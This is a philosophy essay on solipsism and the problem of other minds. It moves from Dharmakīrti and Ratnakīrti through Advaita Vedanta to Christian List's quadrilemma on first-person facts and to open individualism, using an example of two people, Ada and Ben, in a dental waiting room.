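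Even if the example worked, it would show only that two streams can run in parallel. Garfield argues in *I Take Refuge in the Sangha. But how?* that Yogācāra has still not explained intersubjectivity, as opposed to parallel subjectivity. Two people who happened to have matching dreams of a conversation would not have talked to each other.

### People in dreams

Dreams are also the most obvious counterexample to the proof. People in Ben's dreams say things he did not intend to say, though no other stream causes their speech. Dharmakīrti devoted most of his treatise to this objection. He pointed out that realists face it equally, since they also infer minds from behaviour. He then argued that the inference is valid inside the dream. For him, a cognition counts as true if acting on it succeeds, and a dreamer who treats dream people as conscious can hold conversations with them. One obscure verse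 may also mean that we could not dream of other people unless we had first met some.

Henkel finds these replies sufficient, but they do not seem to address the main difficulty. Ben wants to know whether Ada feels anything, not whether it is useful to treat her as though she did. The dream also shows that the fourth step does not follow from the third. Something in Ben's own stream produced the dream person's words without his being aware of intending them, so the lack of a felt intention does not prove that the cause lies outside it.

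This is especially hard for Yogācāra philosophers to dismiss, because their school had a theory of unconscious mental causes. It taught that a "store consciousness" beneath ordinary awareness holds seeds left by past actions, and that these seeds ripen into perceptions. Dharmakīrti himself made little use of this theory, but a solipsist could use it to explain Ada's entire conversation.

### Is this Mill's argument?

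Most scholars read Dharmakīrti's proof as an argument from analogy, like the one Mill gave twelve centuries later. Henkel disagrees and calls it an argument by remainder. On his reading, Dharmakīrti starts from the rule that all deliberate actions come from consciousness, then rules out Ben's consciousness as the source of Ada's actions, which leaves somebody else's. Because this argument does not compare Ada's actions with Ben's, differences between the two people would not weaken it the way they would weaken an analogy.

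Ben still needs a reason to accept the rule, which he has observed only in his own case. Henkel answers that a Buddhist idealist believes that every event has a cause and that all causes are mental, so the only open question is whose consciousness is responsible. This helps, but it makes the proof less neutral between idealists and realists than Dharmakīrti wanted. The proof also leaves open how many other minds there are. Berkeley used similar reasoning to argue that some other mind causes his perceptions, and Henkel objects that God could then cause all of them, so Berkeley and God could be the only minds. Dharmakīrti does not bring in God, but his five steps do not show that Ada and the receptionist have separate streams.

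He thought the proof made other minds only probable, which is enough for everyday life. He also held that we can infer only what kind of thing is present. Ben can infer that there is an intention behind Ada's words, but he cannot know that particular intention directly. Mahanta, in *Can a Vijñānavādi Consistently Admit the Existence of Other Mind?*, calls what Ben infers a "mind-universal". It seems safer to read this as a general type, though the term sounds like a single mind that everyone shares. Similarly, someone who hears barking next door can infer that there is a dog without knowing which dog it is, and this does not imply that all dogs are one dog.

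### Ratnakīrti's refutation

Ratnakīrti, who taught at the monastery of Vikramaśīla in the first half of the eleventh century, wrote a short treatise against Dharmakīrti's proof. He attributed the proof only to "some people", though elsewhere he wrote of Dharmakīrti with great reverence.

Ratnakīrti began by asking what sort of intention is supposed to cause Ada's words. If it is the sort that Ben could perceive, he should conclude that it is not there, because he does not perceive it. If it is intention in general, perceivable or not, then Ben has never observed that it goes with speech, only that his own intentions do. Ratnakīrti compared the fire in a village kitchen with the "fire" that Indian medicine thought digests our food. We learn in the kitchen that smoke comes from fire, but we learn nothing from this about digestive fire, which is a different thing with the same name.

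One defence of Dharmakīrti, used by another Buddhist logician, Mokṣākaragupta, is that intentions are perceivable because each person is aware of their own. Ratnakīrti objected that by this standard even goblins would count as perceivable, because people believed that yogis could see them. Ben's inference depends on what Ben can observe.

So far this is the familiar objection that we cannot generalise about minds from a single case. Ratnakīrti's more original argument concerns the boundary between one stream and another:

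1. If Ada's stream exists as well as mine, there is a difference between the two.
2. I can perceive that two things differ only if I am aware of both.
3. I am aware only of my own stream. If I were aware of an experience, it would belong to my stream.
4. So I cannot perceive the boundary between my stream and hers.
5. I cannot infer it either, because I can infer a thing from a sign only if I have observed that the two go together, and I have never observed this boundary.
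6. Whatever exists is manifest in awareness, and this boundary is not.
7. So ultimately there is no boundary, and there are no other streams.

The first five steps already pose a serious problem for Dharmakīrti. According to Perrett (2017), in *Buddhist idealism and the problem of other minds*, Dharmakīrti asked how we can know that there are other minds, while Ratnakīrti asked how we can even conceive of them. Ratnakīrti's question leads to conceptual solipsism.

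The argument moves from this doubt to a denial mainly in its sixth step. Never having observed something does not ordinarily prove that it doesn't exist, but Ratnakīrti thought it did in the case of awareness, because he identified existing things with what appears in awareness. Patrick McAllister's *Ratnakīrti*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains this view by comparing awareness to light. An ordinary lamp lights up objects that would exist without it, but for Ratnakīrti objects are made of the light of awareness, and nothing exists where it does not shine. A realist can reject this view of existence and therefore reject the argument's conclusion.

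Dharmakīrti was in a weaker position to reject it, because he had used similar reasoning against the existence of matter. He argued that we never find the colour blue apart from awareness of blue, so the two are not distinct. Ben likewise never finds Ada's anger apart from his own awareness that she is angry. If the argument rules out a blue pot outside the mind, it seems to rule out anger in Ada's mind too. Henkel suggests that Dharmakīrti could say that Ben at least learns from "Ada is angry" that something outside him is causing his experience. But if Dharmakīrti allows that something can exist beyond what appears to Ben, he has more difficulty excluding the pot.

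Ratnakīrti has his own difficulty with time, because yesterday's experiences are no more manifest in the present moment than Ada's ache is. Yet he believed that awareness can become clearer through long practice until a person reaches liberation, which requires earlier moments to cause later ones. McAllister finds the question hard but is reasonably certain that Ratnakīrti accepted such a chain of causes. If moments that are not manifest now can belong to that chain, it is unclear why a second chain could not exist.

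Ratnakīrti's doctrinal argument about the Buddha's omniscience may have been more persuasive. Buddhists held that the Buddha was omniscient, so if there were other minds, he would know them. Ratnakīrti argued that merely inferring them would fall short of omniscience, while perceiving them would require a real division between perceiver and perceived, which Yogācāra denies. If there are ultimately no other minds, the Buddha can be omniscient without knowing any. Dharmakīrti had avoided the problem by saying that the Buddha's knowledge is beyond the reach of reason.

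### "Buddhist solipsism" and two levels of truth

Translators have given the two treatises opposite labels. Hidenori Kitagawa called his 1955 English translation of Dharmakīrti's proof "A Refutation of Solipsism" (listed in EAST's *Santānāntarasiddhi by Dharmakīrti*), while Kajiyama (1965) titled his free translation of Ratnakīrti's reply *Buddhist Solipsism*. Scholars still disagree about whether Kajiyama's title was fair.

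Part of the disagreement is about levels of truth. Buddhist philosophers distinguish conventional truth, which is good enough for everyday life, from ultimate truth, which is how things are on final analysis. The standard example is a chariot, which exists conventionally, although analysis finds only wheels, an axle and other parts. Ratnakīrti denied other minds only at the ultimate level. In a passage translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ratnakīrti*, he says he does not mean to remove all doubt about other streams, and he compares his argument to the proof that awareness is undivided. McAllister takes him to mean that neither proof interferes with our everyday beliefs, even though those beliefs are mistaken. Ratnakīrti could therefore go on recommending compassion for others.

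Another objection to Kajiyama's label is that Ratnakīrti's argument also rules out the solipsist as a separate mind. If Ben cannot draw a boundary around Ada's stream, he cannot draw one around his own, so he has no grounds for calling the one awareness "mine". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several scholars conclude that Ratnakīrti did not mean that only his own mind exists. Kachru reads him as showing that we have two conceptions of mind that cannot be measured against each other, one of them entirely first-personal. McAllister does call Ratnakīrti a solipsist for thinking that there is only one awareness, but adds that the world is not "just the realm of a single person".

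These critics are right that Ratnakīrti does not claim to be the only subject. But denying that the one awareness is "mine" does not show that Ada's ache exists. If that awareness contained both her ache and Ben's comfort, Ratnakīrti's view would be close to open individualism. On his principles, however, an ache that is not manifest in this awareness does not ultimately exist, and McAllister thinks the treatise can be read as ruling out even a second, completely isolated awareness. On that reading, Ratnakīrti agrees with the solipsist about which experiences exist and disagrees only about whether they have an owner.

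The two levels of truth help Ada only if her ache and Ben's comfort are on the same level. Most Buddhists can say they are, since "Ada" and "Ben" are both convenient names for streams of momentary experiences. Ratnakīrti cannot easily say this if one awareness is ultimately real and that awareness does not include her ache.

### Shankara's one self

Shankara, who probably lived in the eighth century, also distinguished two levels of truth, but he used them to defend a self that Buddhists denied. He is the most influential philosopher of Advaita Vedanta, a school based on the Upanishads, the ancient texts that later impressed Schopenhauer and Schrödinger. He taught that there is ultimately one self, which is pure, unchanging consciousness, identical with *brahman*, the ground of everything. An individual person, or *jīva*, is this self as it appears in connection with a particular body and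 mind. We take ourselves to be many because we are ignorant of what we are.

At the everyday level, Shankara was close to a realist. In his commentary on the *Brahma Sutras*, he argued against the Buddhist idealists that people who see a post are aware of the post, not just of their own seeing. The idealists said that inner appearances look "as if" they were external. Shankara replied that this comparison assumes there are external things, since nobody says that a man looks like the son of a childless woman, because no such son could exist. At this level, then, the drill next door exists outside Ben's mind, and Ada and Ben are two people who can talk about it until somebody attains liberation.

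Philosophers of the rival Samkhya school argued that if everyone were one self, everyone would be born and die together, and one person's blindness would make everyone blind. Shankara answered by comparing the self to the sun reflected in many vessels of water. When the water in one vessel trembles, the other reflections stay still. An earlier Advaitin, Gaudapada, compared the self to space, which seems divided when jars enclose parts of it. Smoke can fill one jar and leave the others clear. In the same way, Ada can have a toothache that doesn't affect Ben, even if they share one self.

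Both comparisons explain why one self need not have one integrated stream, but they separate the self from what happens in the jars or the water. Smoke in a jar does not change space, and ripples in water do not shake the sun. Shankara accepted this consequence, holding that pain belongs to the body and mind and that the self only witnesses it. He thought people suffer because they identify with a body, much as a parent can feel struck when somebody strikes their child. Shankara's self is aware of Ada's toothache but unharmed by it, unlike Zuboff's universal subject, which has the toothache.

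Shankara is therefore hard to read as a solipsist about experiences at either level. At the everyday level there are many people, each with their own pains and pleasures, while at the ultimate level there is only undivided consciousness, and Ben's experiences are no more real than Ada's.

The comparisons assume several vessels but do not explain what divides one consciousness into many apparent people. Shankara attributed the division to ignorance. Ramanuja, who founded a rival school of Vedanta around 1100, asked whose ignorance it was. He argued that it could not belong to *brahman*, which is pure knowledge, or to individual people, if ignorance is what produces them. Some later Advaitins replied that each person has their own ignorance and that neither the people nor the ignorance had a beginning. Others held that there is only one ignorance, and a few of them concluded that there is only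 one individual.

### One soul whose perception makes the world

The best-known defender of this conclusion is Prakashananda, who probably wrote in the sixteenth century. He combined it with the doctrine that perceiving a thing creates it, so the drill exists only while somebody perceives it. The model for this view is a dream, in which one sleeper meets a crowd of people. Prakashananda gave waking life the same status as dreams, where Shankara had given it a firmer one. This removes the everyday level of reality on which Ada and Ben had been equals.

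What this means for Ada depends on the version. Appayya Dikshita, a sixteenth-century scholar who catalogued the disagreements among Advaitins, described three:

| Version | Who has a soul | Ada's toothache, if Ben has the only soul or shares it |
|---|---|---|
| One soul in one body | One person; other bodies are like figures in that person's dream | Nobody feels it |
| One chief soul | A cosmic soul, Hiranyagarbha; everyone else has only the semblance of one | Belongs to a semblance, as Ben's experiences do |
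| One soul in all bodies | Everybody, and it is the same soul | The soul feels it in Ada's body |

Both versions say there is one individual soul, but they disagree about whether anyone feels Ada's toothache. The one-body version is solipsism about experiences, or as near to it as any of these traditions comes. The all-bodies version is very close to open individualism. To explain why Ben does not remember Ada's pains, its defenders argued that he does not remember the pains of his past lives either, so a difference of body is enough to prevent memory. This is much like Mørch's argument from forgotten dreams, except that it assumes reincarnation.

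### Who teaches whom?

Advaitins believe that people normally reach liberation with the help of a teacher, and their rivals argued that this makes no sense if there is only one self. Ramanuja raised the problem in his commentary on the *Bhagavad Gita*, centuries before Prakashananda. In the poem, the god Krishna tells the warrior Arjuna that he, Arjuna and the assembled kings have always existed. Shankara had explained that Krishna uses the plural because there are many bodies, not many selves. Ramanuja replied that if Krishna does not know that all selves are one, he is not fit to teach it, and if he does know, he has nobody to teach. He compared teaching in the second case to lecturing one's own reflection, which no sane person would do.

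An Advaitin can reply that Krishna still sees Arjuna as separate, just as people still see a mirage after they realise what it is. Ramanuja answered that people who know it is a mirage do not go there to fetch water. This does not seem to fully answer Shankara. On Shankara's view, Arjuna's confusion is as real as anything else in everyday life, so Krishna has an everyday reason to relieve it.

The objection is much stronger against the one-body version of the single-soul doctrine. Suppose Ben is the pupil and Ada the teacher. If Ada has the only soul, Ben is a figure in her dream, and there is nobody for her to free. Madhva, the thirteenth-century founder of a dualist school of Vedanta, argued that a teacher who believed this would have no reason to take pupils. If Ben has the only soul, Ada is a figure in his dream, and he is relying on her to tell him something he does not know.

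Defenders of the doctrine accept that the teacher belongs to the dream, but argue that something unreal can still have a real effect, as when a nightmare wakes the sleeper. Shankara had made a similar point about people who die because they wrongly believe that a poisonous snake has bitten them. But a nightmare wakes people by frightening them, whereas a teacher is supposed to convey a truth. Ben could perhaps accept a dreamed argument if he checked each step himself. He could not accept anything on the authority of a dreamed teacher or scripture, and Advaitins rely heavily on scripture for the claim that there is one self.

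The scriptures also describe sages who reached liberation long ago. If there is only one soul and its liberation ends the dream, nobody has ever been liberated, because the dream is still going on. Appayya reports the reply that those sages were liberated only as a person in a dream might be. Ben would then have no example of anyone succeeding, and no way of telling whether he is the dreamer, since everyone in the dream would claim to be the dreamer.

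## First-person facts and why they press towards solipsism

If one person were dreaming everybody else, Ben could not tell from a complete list of the people in the dream whether he was the dreamer. In 1965 Thomas Nagel noticed a similar gap in descriptions of the waking world. A book could describe every physical object and every person, with all their memories, thoughts and sensations, without using "I", "now" or similar words. It would include Nagel and what he is feeling. List (2024), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, quotes Nagel's conclusion that the book would still leave out "which of the various persons in the world I am".

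In *Eight Arguments for First-Person Realism* (2024), Builes imagines losing his memory in a locked room in New York while an exact duplicate of him is in an identical room in Australia. He could know everything about both men, including where each is, and still not know which one he is.

Almost everyone agrees that he would not know something, but philosophers disagree about whether he would be missing a fact about the world that is not in Nagel's book. First-person realists think he would. If they are right, it is surprisingly hard to explain how two people can exist in the same world.

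### Four claims that cannot all be true

List states four claims that each seem plausible:

- **First-person realism:** every conscious subject has first-person facts.
- **Non-solipsism:** more than one conscious subject is real.
- **Non-fragmentation:** all the facts that hold in a world can hold together.
- **One world:** reality consists of one world, not many.

Let X be everything that Ben is experiencing at a certain moment, including the drill and the comfort of his teeth. Let Y be everything that Ada is experiencing, including her ache. List's argument then runs:

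1. By non-solipsism, Ben and Ada are both real subjects.
2. By first-person realism, there is a fact that Ben would state as "I am in X" and another that Ada would state as "I am in Y".
3. X and Y are complete states, so no single subject could be in both at once.
4. So there is no perspective from which "I am in X" and "I am in Y" are both true, and the two facts cannot hold together.
5. If there is only one world, it contains both facts.
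6. By non-fragmentation, the facts in that world can hold together, which contradicts step 4.

One reply is that "I am in X" is true from Ben's perspective and "I am in Y" is true from Ada's, which is no more contradictory than rain in one town and sunshine in another. List agrees that these longer statements are compatible, but he denies that they state first-person facts, so on his view the rewording avoids the contradiction only by leaving out the facts that produced it. Everyone, including Ada, can accept that "I am in X" is true from Ben's perspective. To conclude "I am in X", Ben has to add that he is Ben, which is the kind of fact that Nagel's book left out.

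A reviewer of List's paper objected that facts can be real without being anything extra. Facts about chairs are real even if they are nothing over and above facts about smaller things. Perhaps "I am in X", when Ben says it, is just the fact that Ben is in X. List answers that these cannot be the same fact, because the fact that Ben is in X is the same from everyone's perspective and a first-person fact is not. This follows from his definition, but it also makes first-person realism a bolder claim than the truism that people experience the world from their own point of view.

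Any three of the four claims are consistent, so there are four ways out:

| Claim given up | What is left |
|---|---|
| First-person realism | One world, in which Ben is in X and Ada is in Y |
| Non-solipsism | One world, in which I am in X and no other subject has first-person facts |
| Non-fragmentation | One world that contains both "I am in X" and "I am in Y", though they cannot hold together |
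| One world | Two worlds, one in which "I am in X" holds and one in which "I am in Y" holds |

### Denying that there are first-person facts

Most current theories of consciousness give up first-person realism, whether or not their supporters say so. On these theories, Ben's "I am in X" and Ada's "Ben is in X" describe the same fact in different ways. Ben can think of that fact in a way that Ada cannot, but no further fact corresponds to his way of thinking.

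Dualists add experiences to the physical facts, but this gives us only facts such as that Ada has an ache and Ben does not. In *The first-personal argument against physicalism* (2023), List therefore argues that first-person facts would refute standard dualism as well as physicalism.

Physicalists can still accept subjective facts in a weaker sense. In *Consciousness, Subjective Facts, and Physicalism*, Van Gulick argues that his version of physicalism predicts the subjective facts Nagel described in his article about bats. These are, roughly, facts that a creature can understand only from a certain kind of viewpoint. Van Gulick's account may explain why we cannot fully grasp what a bat experiences, but it does not add a fact about which creature I am.

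A drawback of this response is that it leaves a tempting question without a satisfying answer. The philosopher Benj Hellie asked in 2013 why, of all subjects, one particular subject's pains are "live" for him. In *The many-worlds theory of consciousness*, List (2022) thinks that this is a reasonable question and that standard theories cannot answer it. Someone who denies first-person facts can reply that Hellie is only asking why Hellie feels Hellie's pains.

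The problem is sharper for Chalmers, who argued in 2012 that an ideal reasoner could work out every truth from the fundamental ones, except truths such as "I am David". He thought the exception was harmless because, even in a completely objective world, we should expect people to have "I" thoughts that nobody could work out in this way. Builes objects that, from the objective facts, we can predict only that many people truly say "I exist", not that I exist. He adds that one could try to explain consciousness away similarly, by explaining why people say they are conscious.

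But the two cases seem different. An explanation of why people talk about toothache may leave out the pain itself, whereas Nagel's book already covers every pain, including Ada's ache and how it feels. When the man in New York learns which room he is in, he can find his place in the description, but he does not discover an experience that it omitted.

Builes also appeals to relief. He imagines being one of two hospital patients, Bob and David, who have lost their memories. He knows that Bob will have a painful operation at noon and that David will not. At noon he feels no pain and thinks, "Thank goodness I'm David!" He already knew what would happen to each patient, so his relief seems to be about some further fact. But people often react to a fact only when they think of it in a particular way. A traveller may know that her train leaves from platform 4 and start running only when she realises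 that platform 4 is the one over there. Few people would conclude that the world contains an extra fact about what is "over there".

### Only my experiences are present

Caspar Hare accepts first-person facts and a single coherent world, but gives up non-solipsism. According to his "egocentric presentism", other creatures can think, notice things and even be in pain in a functional sense, but only one creature's experiences have the special property of being present. If Ben accepted this view, he would say his comfort is present and Ada's ache is absent.

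Hare rejects the symmetry most people would accept, that Ben's comfort is present to Ben and Ada's ache is present to Ada. He says of someone else's pain, "Mine is present and his is absent." His view avoids List's contradiction because it includes no second set of first-person facts to conflict with his own. We can imagine the world from Ada's perspective, but Hare seems to regard such imagined worlds as a kind of fiction.

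Caspar Hare accepts the strange consequence that for millions of years, sentient creatures were born and died without any of their experiences being present. On his view, there were present experiences only once he was born, although he was physically and psychologically unexceptional. List considers this implausible because Hare is so similar to everyone else.

Giovanni Merlo defends a milder version of the view in *Subjectivism and the Mental* (2016). He compares subjective facts to temporary ones. It can simply be true that it is raining, even though it was not true yesterday. Similarly, Merlo thinks, something can simply be true even though it is not true from every point of view.

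Builes applies this to pain, using "PAIN" in capitals for the quality that distinguishes my pains from everyone else's. Ada counts as being in pain because, from her point of view, she is in PAIN. But if I am Ben, nobody in the waiting room is simply in PAIN. Builes denies that this makes Ada a zombie. A zombie has no point of view, so every attempt to imagine what it feels would be equally inaccurate, whereas some of Ben's attempts to imagine Ada's ache can be more accurate than others.

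Many people will also find it arbitrary that my point of view should be the special one. Builes replies that philosophers who think the present moment or the actual world is special face the same question. On their views, this moment is special only temporarily and this world only contingently. Similarly, my point of view is special only subjectively, since from Ada's point of view, hers is the special one.

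The comparison makes the view more coherent but does little to explain why Ada's ache matters. Every moment is present at some time, but Ben's point of view never gives way to hers. If her ache is instead like an event in a merely possible world, it is hard to see why it needs treatment.

Merlo later supported the view with an argument from introspection. The argument is that it appears to me that only my experiences have a felt quality, and in consciousness things are as they appear, so only my experiences have it. The first premise is doubtful, because when Ben introspects, not finding Ada's ache is different from finding that it is not felt. Sartre's description of watching a man in a park suggests that it may even appear to Ben that other people's experiences are felt too. Sartre saw the lawn and chairs as arranged around the man as well as around himself, in a way he could not fully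 take in.

### A world in fragments

The philosopher Kit Fine thought it would be bizarre for reality to be oriented towards him rather than anyone else. He did not endorse first-person realism, but in 2005 he suggested that its supporters should accept that reality is fragmented. Each fragment is a collection of facts that can hold together. "I am in X" and "I am in Y" are both facts, but they belong to different fragments and do not form a coherent whole.

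In *Subjective Facts about Consciousness*, Lipman (2023) explains the idea by treating each subject as a standpoint, meaning something relative to which facts can hold. Moments in time are also standpoints in this sense. A sunflower may be straight at one moment and bent at a later one. While it is straight at a moment, it is also straight without qualification. Lipman thinks subjects work the same way, and that the world itself differs from one subject to another, not just their experiences of it.

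According to List, Lipman leans towards the principle that whatever holds from any subject's standpoint also simply holds. If so, the world is fragmented, because Ben's and Ada's first-person facts are both facts about reality. If we apply the principle only to our own standpoint, we get a view like Hare's or Merlo's instead.

Fragmentalism does not require Ben to believe "I am in X and I am in Y". Lipman suggests that people can take up another person's standpoint through what he calls immersive representation. Ben's representation of what holds from Ada's standpoint can be true, but he keeps it separate from his ordinary beliefs, so he does not take a painkiller for her toothache.

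List thinks fragmentalism would require a major change in how philosophers and scientists think about worlds. We normally reject a theory if it implies incompatible facts. A fragmentalist needs to explain why we should accept some of these conflicts and not others.

Kuijper's master's thesis, *The Irreducible Subjectivity of Consciousness and its Metaphysical Consequences* (2025), supervised by Lipman, considers List's four options and defends fragmentalism. Kuijper rejects views that risk solipsism and prefers one that treats every standpoint as equally real. This is a good reason to choose fragmentalism over egocentric presentism, but someone who denies first-person facts can also treat everyone equally, without making the world incoherent.

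### A world for each subject

List tentatively prefers to give up the claim that there is only one world. In his "many-worlds theory of consciousness", each subject has a "first-personally centred world", which he represents as a pair (w, p), where w contains all the third-person facts and p is the subject's whole perspective on them. Ben's and Ada's worlds have the same w, so both contain the same drill and the fact that Ada has a toothache. They differ only in their first-person facts.

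List compares his theory to David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as ours, although only ours is actual for us. Each of List's worlds is coherent, and Ada's is as real as Ben's, but only Ben's is present for Ben.

List admits the theory is counterintuitive. It also has trouble preserving the fact it was meant to capture. The claim that each world is present for its own subject is true from everyone's perspective, so by List's own test it is a third-person claim. Suppose Nagel's book had an appendix that described every centred world. Ben could read it all, including the page on his own world, and still not know which world was his.

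List can answer that first-person facts hold only within centred worlds, so we should not expect to find them in a description of all the worlds from outside. But if reality as a whole includes everyone's first-person facts, it seems fragmented after all. If it includes only the fact that each of them holds in some world, it seems as impersonal as Nagel's book.

Builes raises a related worry about both fragmentalism and List's theory. The main reasons for believing in first-person facts seem to require that I am special without qualification, not just relative to a fragment or a world. If that is right, first-person realists cannot easily treat everybody equally, and their own arguments lead them towards Hare's solipsism. This is also a reason to doubt those arguments.

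### What if Ada and Ben are the same subject?

List's argument depends on the assumption, in step 3, that no single subject could be in both X and Y. List supports this by saying that he and his reader are distinct subjects with different perspectives. Zuboff, whom List's paper does not discuss, rejects the assumption. He thinks that one subject can hear a concert in one stream of consciousness and study in another. If so, X may be everything in Ben's stream without being everything that Ben's subject experiences, and "I am in X" and "I am in Y" could both be true of the same subject.

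Some first-person realists leave room for this. Builes quotes Merlo as saying that "a single subject having disunified consciousness" seems possible. Builes also imagines surgeons putting half of his brain into a body in a red room and the other half into a body in a blue room. He says he can conceive of waking up in the red room, in the blue room or not at all. Zuboff would add that he could wake up in both.

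Zuboff would also deny that Nagel's book leaves out which person I am. He thinks immediacy is enough to make an experience mine. If the book records that everyone's experiences are immediate, it already implies that I am everyone, and no further fact singles out one person as me. Zuboff believes in only one subject, so he gives up non-solipsism as List defines it, although he thinks Ada's ache is as real as Ben's comfort.

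But this does not entirely remove the gap that Nagel noticed. Suppose we tell the man in New York that he is both himself and his duplicate in Australia. He may believe us and still wonder which room this is. He now wants to know which stream his question belongs to, and he cannot work that out from the fact that both streams are his.

List also says that two first-person facts can hold together only if both hold from the same perspective, as when he sees his computer screen and his desk. The concert and the studying do not meet this condition, even if they have the same subject. We can restate his argument by replacing "I am in X" and "I am in Y" with "Everything experienced here is in X" and "Everything experienced here is in Y", where "here" refers to a stream. These cannot both be true from one perspective, so we face the same four-way choice about streams instead of subjects.

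Zuboff could reasonably reply that there is no extra fact about which stream is "here", because "here" just refers to whichever stream the thought occurs in. But a closed individualist can say the same about "I", and so avoid List's contradiction while still believing that Ada and Ben are two subjects.

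## Does one shared consciousness imply solipsism?

List's "non-solipsism" requires more than one conscious subject, so anyone who thinks we are all the same subject counts as a solipsist by his wording. Martel similarly criticized Kastrup's idealism as "Cosmic Solipsism". Even Mørch, who defends the shared self in her Nautilus essay, writes that on this view "there is nobody around but you".

The charge runs as follows:

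1. There is exactly one subject of experience.
2. I have experiences, so I am a subject.
3. So I am the one subject, and there is no subject but me.
4. The view that there is no subject but me is solipsism.
5. So the view that there is exactly one subject is solipsism.

An open individualist can accept everything up to step 3. The problem is step 4, because "no subject but me" usually also suggests that nobody else feels anything.

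### Two meanings of "only me"

Suppose Ben is the one making this argument. Let *i* be whatever he refers to when he says "I", and let *m* be his stream of consciousness. Step 4 could then be about either of two views:

- Solipsism about experiences: every experience is in *m*.
- Solipsism about subjects: the subject of every experience is *i*.

According to open individualism, one subject has every experience, but those experiences are not all in one mind. Open individualism therefore implies solipsism about subjects (the view that I am the only subject) but contradicts solipsism about experiences (the view that the only experiences are those in my mind). For example, if Ada has a toothache, an open individualist thinks that the toothache exists outside their own mind and that they are its subject.

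The critic can get from one kind of solipsism to the other only if a subject never has more than one stream of consciousness. Open individualists deny this, so the critic has to argue for it.

Solipsism about streams of consciousness can also be true when solipsism about subjects is false. Suppose that Ben's stream is the only one, but that each moment of it has its own subject, as some empty individualists believe. There would then be many subjects, one after another, but no experiences outside Ben's stream, such as a toothache felt by someone across the room.

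An open individualist will say that Ada's stream is mine too. If *m* meant "every stream that is mine", it would therefore contain all experiences, and open individualism would count as solipsism under both definitions. So we have to define *m* without referring to who owns it, for example as the stream that contains the thought Ben is having now. An ordinary solipsist may want to add the dreams that Ben has forgotten, but this doesn't affect the dispute, which is about what else exists. A solipsist's list of all experiences would include only those in Ben's life. Open and closed individualists could both write the same longer list, which would also include Ada's ache and the experiences in billions of other lives.

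Zuboff sometimes counts only one experience. He writes that there is "but one self and one consciousness", and he thinks a single experience can have contents that are not joined together. If there is only one experience, it is misleading to say that some experiences are outside *m*. But he can still say that an ache occurs that is not among the contents of *m*, which contradicts the solipsist.

Kolak's 1986 dissertation, *I Am You*, came eighteen years before the book, and its catalogue entry lists solipsism as one of its subjects. In the abstract, Kolak accepts that each of us has a different stream of consciousness. Like Zuboff, Kolak therefore accepts that the experiences we attribute to other people exist, but disputes who has them.

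### Counting in the waiting room

The table applies the distinction to Ada and Ben, with Ben as the "I". It leaves out anything a cosmic mind might experience apart from the two of them.

| View | Streams | Subjects | Does Ada's toothache exist? | Is it mine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed individualism | 2 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Open individualism | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Cosmic mind, if each person is a separate subject | 2 | 2, or 3 with the cosmic mind | Yes | No |
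| Cosmic mind, if it is the only subject and I am it | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| One soul, present in all bodies | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| One soul, present only in Ben's body | 1 | 1 | No | There is no toothache to own |
| Solipsism about experiences, with one subject per stream | 1 | 1 | No | There is no toothache to own |

The table has two rows for the cosmic mind because Kastrup has described it both as many subjects and as one. If different alters are different subjects, step 1 of the charge is false. If there is only one subject and Ben is that subject, the view agrees with open individualism on everything in the table, even if it also makes claims about the nature of the drill.

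A third version would make the cosmic mind, not Ben, the only subject. Ben would be a mere appearance in it and would have no experiences, so step 2 would be false when he says it. Aquinas raised this difficulty for Averroes.

The critic is right about the one-body version of the single-soul doctrine, which matches solipsism in every column. If the soul is in Ada's body instead, her toothache exists and nobody feels Ben's comfort. The all-bodies version does not have this result, though it has the same name.

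### Is List's usage a good one?

List explains non-solipsism by saying that consciousness occurs in many subjects besides himself, including at least everyone who is awake and plausibly the great apes. This combines a claim about where consciousness occurs with a claim about how many subjects there are. An open individualist accepts that consciousness occurs in all of those bodies but denies that there are many subjects.

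List's main objection to solipsism is that it makes an exception of one person among many similar ones. This is a good objection to the view that only Ben's body has experiences. It doesn't apply to Zuboff, who treats Ada and Ben exactly alike and says there is "no exclusive mine centring on one organism".

McCarty quotes a different definition from Rudolf Eisler's influential philosophical dictionary of 1904, which says that solipsism is the view that only the "I" exists and that "nothing outside the consciousness of that I exists". If the "I" is a universal subject, an idealist could accept this definition and still believe in billions of toothaches. McCarty's own account requires completeness, but it does not even imply that the solipsist is the only conscious subject. An open individualist would not meet the completeness requirement, because open individualism implies that a great deal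 is missing from what appears to Ben.

Defining solipsism by the number of subjects suits List's argument about first-person facts, but it has an odd result as a general definition. If Ben's stream were the only one but had a new subject every moment, there would be more than one conscious subject, so List would have to call solipsism false even though Ada would be a zombie. Most people who worry about solipsism worry that others have no experiences, so the existence of other experiences seems a better test than the number of subjects. Open individualists should still admit to solipsism about subjects, since they believe there is only one.

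### If separateness is an illusion, are other people an illusion too?

A critic might accept these distinctions and say that they do not help. If open individualism is right, Ben is wrong about something as obvious as the difference between himself and Ada, and the critic could ask why he should still trust his belief that she feels anything.

The simplest answer is that discovering that two things are one does not make either disappear. The planet did not vanish when astronomers discovered that the morning star and the evening star were the same. *Awareness Monism (9/11)*, part of a master's thesis by the blogger Edralis, quotes Kolak's contrast with Parfit, "On Parfit's view, the illusion is identity." Kolak thought that the illusion was non-identity and that memory caused it. Ben remembers his own breakfast but not Ada's, so he supposes that a different subject ate hers.

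Kolak's comparison with dreams makes the critic's worry more understandable. In a dream, the streets, the strangers and the dreamer's own body all occur in one mind, so he thought the dreamer was all of them. He said the same of the waking world as it appears to me. But this is about Ada as she looks and sounds to Ben, and a solipsist can fully agree with it. Kolak also claimed that one person can have several independent streams of experience at once. The dream does not support this claim, because nobody feels the toothache of a woman in Ben's dream. Edralis notes that dreams lack the intersubjectivity we ascribe to waking life, and that is the most important difference between them for this question.

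Andy Weir's short story "The Egg", which Mørch retells in Nautilus, is a better illustration. A man who has died learns from a mysterious being that he will be reincarnated until he has lived every human life, including those of his family and friends. So whenever he talked to a friend, the conversation had two sides, and he experienced both from within. Mørch's view differs only in that the man would live all these lives at once. A dreamer and the man in the story could both say "Everyone I met was me", but only the dreamer would be a solipsist about experiences.

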